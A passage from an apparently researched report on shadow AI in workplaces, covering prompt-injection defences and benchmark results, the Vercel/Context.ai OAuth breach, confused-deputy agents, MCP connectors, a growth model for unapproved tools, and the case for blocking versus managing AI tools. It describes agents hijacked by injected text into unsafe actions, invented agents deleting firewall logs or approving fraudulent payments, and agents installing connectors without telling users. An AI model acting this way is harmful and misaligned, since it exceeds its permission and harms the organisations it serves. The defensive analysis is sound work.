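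For these reasons David C puts more weight on limiting what a deceived model can do. He recommends giving a model no more power than the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the company can't open its payment system, so an assistant reading his email shouldn't be able to either. Ordinary software can enforce this rule without judging what the text means.

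*NetInjectBench* (2026) compares the two approaches on agents that manage computer networks. When the only defence was an instruction to act safely, strong attacks led to unsafe actions 38% of the time. Having a language model check each decision reduced this to 15%. A policy gate, a separate program that refuses risky actions unless they carry proof of authorisation, let no unsafe actions through. This result is partly built into the test, because none of the attacks carried such proof. The models tested were also small. Still, the gate worked equally well on every model, while the instructions protected some and barely helped others.

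An assistant that can't act on a stranger's email is less useful, because it can't book a meeting that a new customer asks for. Schneier and Raghavan think an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection.

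### The Vercel breach

An attacker can get an employee's data by stealing from the company that runs her AI tool, without having to deceive the tool itself. When she clicks "allow" on a request to connect the tool to her work account, she creates an OAuth grant, which lets the tool act in that account. *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026) explains how this works with a Google account. Google issues the tool a pair of tokens, which are strings of characters that work like a key. The tool's maker stores them on its own servers and presents them whenever it needs to read her files. She doesn't have to give the maker her password, but anyone who steals the tokens can use them without the password or the second check, such as a code on her phone, that protects an ordinary login.

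In April 2026 this happened to Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications for software developers. The attack began at Context.ai, a small supplier of AI tools. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* reports that several security firms traced the breach to malware that infected a device on 17 February, allegedly one belonging to a Context.ai employee. One of the firms, Hudson Rock, said it had logs of the employee searching for ways to cheat at the online game Roblox. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* identifies the malware as Lumma Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords and tokens, and says the employee downloaded it bundled with a cheat.

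The attacker then got into the cloud servers that ran Context.ai's AI Office Suite, whose agents built presentations and spreadsheets and could act in users' other applications. Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March. According to its statement, *Security Update* (2026), it hired investigators, told one customer it knew was affected, and shut the servers down. In April, it learned from Vercel that the attacker had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

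One of those tokens belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The attacker used it to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel. Vercel (2026) says the attacker then used that account to reach the employee's account on Vercel's own platform, and from there some of the company's internal systems. People often use a work Google account to sign in to other services or reset their passwords, so an attacker who controls it can get into many other accounts.

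In those systems the attacker found customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application reads when it runs. They often include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, and it stored those values in a form that nobody could read back. It had found no evidence that the attacker obtained any of them, but he did decrypt variables that customers had not marked. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", which means only that the customer had not turned the setting on. They could still contain secrets, so Vercel told the affected customers to treat any passwords and keys among them as exposed and replace them. Deleting a Vercel account was not enough, since a stolen database password works until someone changes it.

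Vercel said a limited number of customers were affected, then found a few more in a wider search of its logs. It worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to confirm that the attacker had not tampered with the free software packages Vercel publishes. Such tampering would have spread the damage to far more companies. Someone demanded a ransom of $2 million. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after announcing it.

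Trend Micro estimates that the attack took about two months, from the infected device to the stolen variables. The security company says such attacks are hard to detect because the attacker uses permissions the application legitimately holds. In this case, the thief's requests looked to Google like the tool doing what the employee had allowed.

Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, which said that Vercel was "not a Context customer". The employee had signed up alone for a consumer product. Companies commonly review a supplier's security before they buy from it, but Vercel had bought nothing and so had no supplier to review. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* therefore says that the attackers exploited a "definition gap" rather than a procurement gap. Vercel could still have closed that gap by restricting which applications employees could connect. Context.ai, which had every reason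 to share the blame, said that Vercel's own settings appeared to let an employee grant such broad access to its Google systems.

None of this required a language model to make a mistake. Thieves had done much the same in 2025 with tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft. An executive quoted by SecurityBrief UK, comparing the two breaches, said the earlier one reached hundreds of companies. According to Vercel's bulletin, the theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. AI tools do make the old problem worse. An assistant is more useful the more it can open, so its maker has good reason to ask for access to everything.

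### Agents that lend their authority

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with few privileges manipulates into doing what they could not do themselves. ASD's ACSC and its partners imagine an agent that installs security updates on a company's computers and has permission to change almost any file on them. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply the latest update and also clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The employee doesn't have permission to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

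The longer example involves an agent that approves purchases and has broad access to the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to send carefully worded requests, which lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays discovery. Both cases are invented, but agents already perform each step in them.

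In ordinary software, programmers guard against confused deputies by checking whether the person making a request has the right to what they are asking for. With an agent, that check requires knowing who is asking. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they can't reliably tell, and work by Ye and colleagues suggests why. A company can still make the check outside the model, but many give an agent broad access once, at installation, to avoid interruptions later.

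An employee's personal agent acts with her own access rights, so she gains nothing by deceiving it, but an outsider who gets text in front of it can use all of her access. The risk depends heavily on the agent's connectors, the small programs that link it to mail, files and databases. Many follow the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Canale and Soulis quote its documentation, which says that a connector on a user's computer "runs with your user account permissions", so it can open any file that she can, whether or not its task requires it. A malicious connector can also hijack an agent through the description it gives the agent of itself.

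Connectors are already common among programmers. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developers' machines, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP connector and 43% used two or more AI coding programs. Some of the connectors were missing from the company's central inventory. They also cite a study of 177,436 agent tools, in which tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, grew from 27% to 65% of use in little more than a year. These figures mostly describe software development, so they don't show how an accounts department uses such tools.

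### Tools that create more tools

In the same paper, from November 2026, Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make the number of unapproved tools grow much faster than employees alone did. Employees used to find unapproved tools that other people had made, but now they can ask an agent to write one. The agent may also install connectors or schedule scripts without telling them, and some of what it leaves behind may itself call a language model and create more.

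They express this in a simple equation for the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next:

X next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × X this month + ρA

Here δ is the share of tools that the company removes or people abandon each month. φ is the share of tools that are agentic, and σ is the number of new tools each agentic tool creates per month with no human involved. A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of tools each of these employees creates per month.

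If σφ, the rate at which tools multiply, is lower than δ, the rate at which they disappear, the number of tools levels off at ρA ÷ (δ − σφ). If σφ is higher than δ, the number grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

Suppose a company has 1,000 unapproved tools and 100 employees who use unapproved agents, and each of these employees creates one tool every two months. That adds 50 tools a month. A tenth of all tools disappear each month, which removes 100. If a fifth of the tools are agentic and each creates one new tool every four months, those 200 tools add another 50, so the total stays at 1,000. If no tools created others, the total would settle at 500.

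If each agentic tool now creates three new ones every four months, σφ is 0.15, which exceeds the removal rate of 0.10. The agentic tools add 150 in the first month, and the total rises to 1,100. It reaches about 2,600 after a year and about 5,450 after two years. If the company doubles its removal rate to 20% a month, the total falls towards 1,000, which is still twice the level without self-reproducing tools. The company therefore needs to slow the creation of tools as well as remove them, for example by offering approved alternatives and limiting what agents may install.

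All these numbers are invented, as are those in Canale and Soulis's graphs. They write that the model "does not measure anything", and they do not claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. The threshold depends on σ, the rate at which tools create other tools unaided, and they know of no measurement of it. The nearest real-world example may be the software vendor where more than a dozen agents saved the same faulty method for publishing screenshots, but those agents were copying instructions while working for engineers, which is far from tools building tools on their own. The equation also leaves out anything that would slow growth in practice, such as the cost of running the models or a shortage of useful things to automate.

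Even if the number of tools did grow explosively, it would be a crude measure of danger. A thousand scripts that rename files may add less to the attack surface than one connector that can read the finance director's mail. Canale and Soulis use the model mainly to argue for finding unapproved tools, and they built a program that detects agents on employees' computers to help find them.

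## The case for blocking tools until they are shown to be safe

The strictest response to shadow AI is to block a tool until someone has shown that it is safe enough for the work. A company can block a chatbot by refusing connections to its website on the company network, and an agent by preventing employees from installing it on work computers. A written rule covers whatever these blocks miss. People who favour blocking rarely object to AI itself, but they think whoever wants a tool should have to show that it is safe enough, because the company and its customers bear the loss if it is unsafe.

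### Reasons to refuse first

Samsung gave the central reason for blocking AI tools in the memo that announced its ban in May 2023. According to The Star's *Samsung bans staff’s AI use after spotting ChatGPT data leak* (2023), the company worried that data sent to services like ChatGPT and Google Bard was stored on outside servers, where it would be hard to retrieve and delete, and that other users might see it. In December 2025, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, made a similar argument about web browsers with built-in AI. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), which disagrees with Gartner's advice, quotes its warning that losing data to such a browser's maker is "irreversible and untraceable". This warning is about right for personal accounts but too strong for most business accounts.

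Blocking a useful tool also has a drawback, because employees go on writing their own summaries. The company can end that drawback whenever it likes by approving the tool, but it has no equivalent way to end a leak.

Much of the data at stake concerns people outside the company. Nobody asked the applicants in the New South Wales spreadsheet whether a contractor could put their health information into ChatGPT. Risking a patient's records is much harder to justify than risking the company's own product plans. Chris Anderson, whose company ByteNova develops AI for people's own devices and so competes with online services, said in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* that such data can't simply be "reset" after a leak.

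Some organisations also have legal duties. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators of services such as water and power to register their assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a programme for managing risks, including those from suppliers and staff. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that these duties depend on an operator knowing what systems it has and being able to reconstruct what happened after a failure. It can do neither for a chatbot it doesn't know about. A failure at one operator can also spread to others, so people may lose their water because of a mistake by a company they have never dealt with.

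Another reason to block AI tools until they are shown to be safe is that some flaws, such as prompt injection, have no known fix. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan warn that the problem gets worse when people give AI systems tools and let them act alone. They write that people are by instinct especially careful about anything they can't reverse, and stop to think when something feels wrong. They consider the lack of such a reflex in language models an engineering failure.

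Gartner advises blocking AI browsers until companies can manage the risks adequately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* quotes Gartner's report as saying that "eliminating all risks is unlikely". Requiring proof of complete safety would keep agents out for ever, since nobody can show that a model is immune to attack. "Safe" therefore has to mean safe enough for a particular company and task, and someone has to decide what qualifies.

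Finally, blocking a tool from the start is easier than removing it once staff are using it. A manager at one of the Australian operators said that staff were already using ChatGPT when its policies arrived, and had kept using it. Agents can also leave behind scripts and connectors, each of which someone has to find before the company can retire it. When Canale and Soulis tested their detection program on a single computer, only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. When Chinese authorities acted against an agent called OpenClaw in March 2026, they told several organisations to report copies that staff had already installed, for security checks and possible removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). That search relies on employees admitting they installed it. An organisation that had blocked the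 agent from the start would have had far fewer copies to find.

### What waiting is worth

Part of this argument is what economists call option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open while useful information is still on its way. A company that blocks a tool this year can approve it next year, but if it adopts the tool and its customer records leak, it can't undo the leak.

Suppose a tool will turn out to be worth either +100 or −80 to a company, with equal chance, and that a company which adopts it is stuck with the result. Adopting now is worth, on average:

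½ × 100 + ½ × (−80) = 10

This is a reasonable bet. But suppose the company waits a year, learns which kind of tool it is, and adopts it only if it is good. It then gains 100 half the time and loses nothing the other half, for an average of 50. A gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the company divides by 1.1:

(½ × 100 + ½ × 0) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 45

Waiting is worth about 35 more than adopting now. This difference is the option value, and it comes entirely from avoiding the bad outcome. A manager who decides to go ahead based only on the average of 10 overlooks the option value.

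The calculation assumes that waiting reveals the answer. If there is only a probability p that it does, and otherwise the company adopts a year later knowing no more than before, waiting is worth:

(50p + 10 × (1 − p)) ÷ 1.1

This exceeds 10 whenever p is above 0.025. Even a chance of just over one in forty of learning the truth therefore justifies the delay in this example, because a wasted year costs less than 1. In practice, a year's delay may cost much more than 10% of a tool's value, for instance if competitors use the time to win customers. But if the delay were certain to reveal the truth, adopting at once would be better only if waiting destroyed more than four-fifths of the value.

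Better odds or a smaller loss would do more to weaken the case for waiting. If the tool has a 95% chance of being good, adopting now is worth 91 and waiting about 86. If instead the company can back out of a bad tool at a cost of 5 rather than 80, adopting now is worth 47.5, slightly more than waiting. The example therefore supports blocking a tool when a mistake would be large and permanent, but gives little reason to block one that the company can switch off cheaply.

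A company that waits can learn from security improvements and other companies' breaches, but it still has to check its own systems. A company that put off AI browsers in December 2025 could see by July that at least one model had become very hard to hijack in a browser. It could also learn from the Vercel breach. It could use the year to check whether its own salary files were open to all staff, although supporters of early adoption reply that a company learns little about its own use of a tool until people start using it.

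### Blocks in practice

Samsung's ban lasted about three years. Digital Trends reported that it covered company-owned computers, tablets and phones, as well as Samsung's internal networks. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, quotes the memo's threat of discipline "up to and including termination of employment" for breaking the security rules. Samsung soon said the ban was temporary and promised to create its own tools for translating and summarising documents. It later encouraged staff to use Gauss, its in-house AI platform.

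Samsung then restored access to external AI tools in stages. In April and May 2026 it had 2,500 employees try ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. On 12 June it allowed all three in its consumer device division. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reported that the chip division, where the 2023 leaks had happened, had no date yet for access, and that Gauss would stay because it connects to the company's internal systems. On 21 June OpenAI announced, in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), that the business version of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex were being extended to all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea. By August a chip unit, System LSI, was using Claude Code for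 semiconductor work, according to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung’s chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development*.

Samsung's ban is the best-known example of a block that did what supporters say a block should do, which is to keep AI tools out while the company arranges something better. In 2023 its engineers were pasting code into a public chatbot that could train on it. After a trial, they got a business product in 2026, under policies that Samsung was still adapting to different jobs. Samsung said it wanted to give employees more choice and speed up its use of AI, but it did not cite proof that the tools were safe as a reason for restoring access. The trial tested how usable and effective the services were. Both the leaks that the ban prevented and the work that it slowed down are hard to count.

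In *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, the Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts told security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". These newer products, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, have a sidebar that can send the page on screen, other open tabs and browsing history to the maker's servers. They can also click, fill in forms and buy things for the user. The analysts worried most that a browser would carry out instructions hidden in a web page. They also worried about mundane errors, such as booking the wrong flight, and about employees getting the browser to complete their compulsory security training. They wrote that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to keep the block for longer.

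Gartner suggested that a company could lower the risk by assessing the AI service behind a browser. Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that this would be extremely hard, because makers won't let customers audit how their models work. This is a problem for a policy of blocking tools until they are shown to be safe, since the customer may never see the evidence needed to decide. Published attack tests and the supplier's contract may be the best most companies can get.

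OpenClaw prompted faster action. It is a free agent that runs on a person's own computer, takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can run commands and manage files. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reported that Gartner had called its risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". In early February 2026, three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, told employees that they were restricting it, according to The Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026). Kakao restricted it on its corporate network and work devices to protect the company's information assets, according to a company statement quoted in Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. China's industry ministry at first urged companies to check their exposure but did not ban OpenClaw.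 In March, Chinese state enterprises and government agencies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices. For some employees the ban extended to personal phones on the company's network, according to sources cited in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

By May, some advice had moved from keeping OpenClaw out to containing it. Gartner's *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), a Chinese-language webinar on the agent's risks and how to defend against them, included a part on safe use and noted that employees were pressing to use OpenClaw. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) warned of serious risks but acknowledged "real productivity benefits" and referred readers to a government case study on deploying the agent responsibly.

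Other blocks depend on where a model comes from. In February 2025, many large South Korean companies barred the chatbot made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Industry officials told The Korea Times (2025) that the ban would stay in place until fears of data leaks were fully resolved. DeepSeek was also the only AI system that all 27 Australian infrastructure operators had blocked, on government advice.

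In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees went further and recommended barring Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from federal contract work (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The proposal is not yet a rule. The fear behind the DeepSeek bans, that data would travel to China, applies less directly to a downloaded model, because a company can run it on its own servers. The chairs based their case partly on a warning that removing the models would take years once American companies had built products on them.

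### Products, data and powers

Most of these blocks name a product, so they are easy to write and a network filter can apply them, but they go out of date quickly. In its criticism of Gartner, Security Boulevard objected that the same capabilities now come inside Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom, and that an employee who can't use an AI browser can paste the same document into a chatbot. It concluded that companies should buy tools to monitor AI use, and named several suppliers. The objection is a good one against a list of banned products, but it does not address Gartner's point about what happens to the data.

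A company can instead block a class of data. The Asia Business Daily's *From Korean IT Companies to AI Main Ministry* reported that Naver prohibited work use of any AI service that stores data on external servers. The rule did not name DeepSeek, and it also covers services that have yet to launch. A narrower rule would let employees use an outside chatbot for public material but never for customer records. Sophos, a security company, similarly said that people could run OpenClaw safely only in a disposable test environment with no access to sensitive data. Data rules are harder to enforce than product bans because someone has to recognise the sensitive material, even when an employee has reworded it.

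The third option is to block specific actions, such as writing to live systems, sending email outside the company or making payments. Some of the Australian operators turned off agent functions and left the rest of the product available. A company can enforce these blocks outside the model. If an agent's account on the customer database is read-only, the database will reject a command to delete records, whatever led the agent to issue it. The agent can still leak anything it reads, so the company still has to limit the data it can read.

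Judging by the reasons they give, supporters of blocking defend limits on data most firmly. They usually present bans on products as temporary. Samsung said so within days, Gartner put "for Now" in its title, and the Korean companies tied their DeepSeek ban to a condition. In each case they chiefly or partly feared losing data for good, and a better model cannot recover a leaked file. They are nearly as firm about limits on what AI tools can do. Gartner expects mistakes by agents to "remain a concern" even after other risks have fallen, so it thinks cautious organisations may need to wait longer. But the harm from a wrong action varies more. A company can restore a deleted table from a backup or cancel the wrong flight, while a payment to a criminal may be unrecoverable within an hour.

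## The case for managing AI use, and whether blocks hold

People who favour managing AI use share most of the fears behind blocking it, but they doubt that blocks work. They argue that an employee who has learned to draft a report in ten minutes with a chatbot won't go back to spending an afternoon on it because the company bans chatbots. They expect her to use her own phone and a personal account, which the company can't monitor. They would rather give her a good tool under a business contract, then control which data it can reach and what it can do.

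Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, write that a ban without a usable alternative tends to make employees hide their AI use instead of experimenting openly. Goyal (2026), in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*, argues that bans increase a company's security risks. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) quotes US senator Elissa Slotkin, who refused to put her "head in the sand and pretend" that her young staff wouldn't find new uses for AI. Her office lets staff use AI to improve their work but not to produce finished speeches. It requires them to take training, prohibits them from uploading constituents' personal information, and carries out unannounced spot checks.

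### The parts of a managed programme

A managed programme starts with an approved tool at least as useful as the public one. If the company's chatbot runs on an old model or can't open a long document, staff have a reason to go back to the public one. Bello and Hastings trace personal AI use partly to approved systems that are slow, unavailable or unsuited to the task, and they want the permitted option to be the most convenient.

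The company then sorts its data into classes and sets a rule for each. A simple scheme might look like this:

| Class of data | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A published brochure | Any AI tool |
| Internal | Notes from a routine meeting | Approved tools only |
| Confidential | A customer's contract | Approved tools only, with no training on the data and a short storage period |
| Restricted | Health records, legal advice | No AI tool without specific permission |

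The US Senate has used a two-class version since October 2025, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. One class is for non-sensitive data and the other is for official Senate data, and a tool needs approval for the class of data staff want to use it with. Legal advice belongs in the strictest class partly because of *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 US ruling that Bello and Hastings discuss. A defendant had entered case strategy into a consumer AI assistant, and the court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect it.

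Employees open the approved tool with their company login, so they lose access when they leave and an administrator closes that account. Some providers let a company allow only company accounts on its network, so an employee can log in to a chatbot website with her business account but not her personal one. This is more precise than blocking the whole site, but it works only on networks and devices that the company controls.

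Administrators also approve OAuth grants before a tool can act in a work account. Google and Microsoft both let a business customer restrict which applications its employees can connect. An employee who tries to connect a restricted application can send a request to an administrator, who checks the application's maker and how much access it would get. An administrator at Vercel might well have refused the "Allow All" grant that led to the company's breach. Administrators have to answer quickly, though, or employees will connect the tool to a personal account instead.

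New tools need a fast route through review. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures adopt technology, told a US House subcommittee that the House put every proposed tool through the same security assessment, whatever its risk (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson, 2026). Approval often took more than a year, and some proposals got no formal answer. Wilson asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and sort proposals by risk. Minor updates to approved products would move quickly, while a tool that needed sensitive data about constituents would still get a full review. People who favour blocking tools until they are shown to be safe have just as much reason to want faster reviews, because a temporary block becomes permanent if nobody does the review.

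Finally, the company can warn people at the moment of use. If an employee pastes a customer's record into a public chatbot, data loss prevention software can point her to the approved tool, ask her for a reason, or stop the transfer. Canale and Soulis's program for detecting agents shows the user a notice and records that she has acknowledged it, but never blocks the agent. A warning can help someone who has forgotten the rule or never knew it, but will do little to stop someone who has decided to ignore the rule.

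None of these controls catches a false answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US case, a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge imposed sanctions. No confidential data had leaked, so data controls would not have caught the error. Bello and Hastings therefore want a named person to be responsible for AI-assisted work and someone to check it before it goes out.

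### When a ban lowers risk

Bans almost certainly lead some employees to hide their AI use. Whether a ban leaves the company worse off depends on how many others stop using AI and how much more dangerous hidden use is than visible use.

Suppose employees put 1,000 requests a week to a public chatbot on their work computers. The company bans it, which stops 700 of these requests and moves the other 300 to personal phones. If a hidden request is twice as risky as a visible one, the total risk falls from 1,000 units to 600. More generally, if a share m of the use continues in hiding and each hidden use is k times as risky as before, the ban increases total risk only when:

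m × k > 1

If 30% of AI use continued despite a block, hidden use would have to be more than 3.3 times as risky as managed use for the block to increase total risk. If 80% continued, the threshold would be 1.25 times.

Suppose the company instead supplies an approved tool that attracts 800 of the 1,000 requests, each with a quarter of the original risk, while the other 200 move to phones. The total risk is 800 × ¼ + 200 × 2 = 600 units, the same as under the ban, but employees get help with all 1,000 requests instead of 300. However, a good approved tool may encourage people to use AI much more. Another 2,000 requests at a quarter of the risk would add 500 units, so a managed programme can carry more total risk than a ban even if each request is much safer.

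All these numbers are invented. Measuring the real ones is difficult because employees have good reason to conceal what they do after a ban.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's national ban on ChatGPT provides some evidence. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the sudden announcement to study what happens when people lose a chatbot they have been using.

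The two economists collected the public activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the Monday to Thursday before the ban with the Monday to Thursday after it, leaving out the next day because it was Good Friday. They then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. For example, if activity rose by 3% in Italy and by 1% elsewhere, they would attribute the two-point difference to the ban. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the ban, Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as those in the other countries. To test that assumption, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for two periods without a ban and found almost no effect.

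Overall, Italian users produced about as much as before, but they closed fewer "issues" (reported faults or tasks). Users closed an issue on about 1.4% of days on average, and the ban reduced that by just under half a percentage point. Among users with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, the chance of any productive activity rose by about 10% for two business days and then fell back. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. The finding on accepted changes held up when the economists corrected for testing many outcomes, but the rise in output became much less certain.

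Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they struggled to spot, but allow that it may just have distracted them. Programmers could still use GitHub's coding assistant, so they had not lost all AI help.

In an earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported a much more dramatic result, a fall of around 50% in the output of Italian developers in the first two business days of the ban. They measured output as the chance that a user would publish a finished version of a program, and the fall appeared only among users who had listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their work showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is poor evidence of the harm from a ban.

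The newer result weakens a common argument for managed use, that bans waste employees' time. But it covers four days in 2023, when ChatGPT was far less capable than today's tools. A company that blocked a coding agent now could lose much more, and a longer ban might have different effects.

The study supports them better on circumvention. People could get round the block with a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. They measured searches on Google's index, which sets the busiest day in the period at 100. Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Searching for a VPN doesn't mean using one, so the economists also looked at Tor,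 a network that hides where a user is. The number of Italians entering Tor through unlisted bridges, which are harder to block, averaged about 9% above the estimate, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

Some Italians therefore got round the ban, but Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't tell how many, because they had no daily figures for VPN use and people use Tor for many other purposes. They point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on company devices and networks, so much of the evasion may have happened on private devices at home, where supporters of managed use say it would go.

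An employer's ban is in some ways easier to evade than the Italian block, because an employee can use her phone's mobile connection and doesn't need a VPN. However, she can lose her job for breaking the rule, a risk the Italian block itself didn't create. She also has to get the material onto her phone, which is easy if she wants help wording an email but impractical if she has to retype a 12,000-row spreadsheet. A block on work computers should therefore do more to prevent large leaks than small ones, especially if the company also stops staff from sending files to personal accounts.

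Bello and Hastings describe one large leak that did go through a personal device. In 2026 an employee of a US community bank used a personal account to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank considered the leak serious enough to report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It then blocked unapproved AI websites and tightened access to its data. Tighter access addresses this kind of leak more directly, since a block on the bank's network can't stop an upload from a phone.

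The one Australian infrastructure operator that reported no shadow AI credited its early blocks, and it may be right. This is some evidence for blocking, but an operator that has blocked AI at work is badly placed to know whether its staff use it on their phones.

### A model of written bans

Canale and Soulis cite Bello and Hastings for a stronger conclusion, that prohibition leaves risk close to what it would be with no controls. Bello and Hastings model what happens when employees use personal AI accounts for work, but do not measure leaks at any company.

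Bello and Hastings describe five levels of control, from a written ban to continuous monitoring. They list seven types of security software and services, such as data loss prevention and web filters, and count how many a company uses at each level. From this they calculate a "gap", the share of the protection in published AI risk frameworks that the company can't enforce. Those frameworks assume that an organisation owns its AI tools. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the protection can still be enforced when the account belongs to an employee. After allowing for risks that the frameworks don't cover at all, they get a starting gap of 0.77. The gap then falls as the company adds controls:

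gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use)

| Level | Controls in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written ban only | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Informal guidance and some scanning for sensitive data | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Approved tools, training, data loss prevention and web filters | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Added controls on cloud services, application settings and access | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
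| 5. All controls, with continuous monitoring | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Bello and Hastings's result for prohibition follows from how they define it. A company at the first level has written a rule but done nothing to enforce it, so it has none of the seven controls and its gap stays at the starting value. Web filters, which can block a chatbot, appear only at the third level. The model therefore doesn't apply to a company like Samsung, whose ban covered its devices and internal networks. It also leaves out the main argument against bans. Bello and Hastings discuss employees' motives but don't include them in the calculation, so the gap would be the same even if every employee obeyed the ban.

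Bello and Hastings also estimate the risk of leaks, the time needed to detect them and the size of the attack surface, taking some values from research and industry reports and assuming others. They varied the share of protection that remains enforceable from 15% to 40%, and the gap always fell as controls increased, because the formula subtracts something for every control. They acknowledge this, call the model "directional" and leave testing for later.

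The model does illustrate the modest point that a written rule is not a control. Many companies have little more than that. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports on a survey of 400 people responsible for IT security at companies with more than 500 employees, half in the UK and half in the US. Of these, 98% said their company had an AI policy, but 35% had written rules on what staff must not enter into AI tools and no technical means of enforcing them. Only 54% could block or restrict unapproved tools, and another 32% could detect shadow AI but not consistently stop it.

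### Leaks through approved tools

The same survey provides the main objection to managed use, which is that a company supplying an approved AI tool may seem to be causing the leaks it wants to prevent. Of the 400 security leaders questioned, 47% had experienced a leak of sensitive data through an AI tool, and 77% of those said an approved tool was involved (roughly 145 of 188 organisations).

But the 77% doesn't show that approved tools are riskier per request, because that depends on how much people use each kind. Suppose a group of companies has 100 incidents, 77 through approved tools and 23 through unapproved ones. If employees make 90,000 requests to approved tools and 10,000 to unapproved ones, the approved tools have about 0.86 incidents per thousand requests and the unapproved ones have 2.3, which makes the unapproved tools 2.7 times as risky. If employees split the same 100,000 requests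 evenly, the approved tools are 3.3 times as risky. The published results don't include the amount of use, so either case is possible.

Even this calculation requires more precision than the survey provides. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes the 77% as a share of incidents, but BlackFog's founder, Darren Williams, describes it as a share of organisations. These measures can differ because an organisation may have had several incidents, some through approved tools and some through unapproved ones. Companies are also more likely to notice a leak through a tool they monitor than one through an employee's phone. Only 48% of those surveyed could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. The 77% figure also does not distinguish between a contract pasted into a business account, where the provider has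 promised not to train on it, and a file that reached the public.

BlackFog, which commissioned the survey, sells software that stops data from leaving companies. Williams concludes that security teams have to control what people share with AI tools as well as which tools they allow, and this conclusion helps sell his product. But supporters of managed use already recommend the same thing, and the earlier cases of badly protected salary files and published screenshots also support it. The survey is therefore a better argument against approving a tool without controlling what people share with it than against a full managed programme. Agents may be the weakest part of many such programmes, since 56% of respondents said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls.

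### The House of Representatives and Copilot

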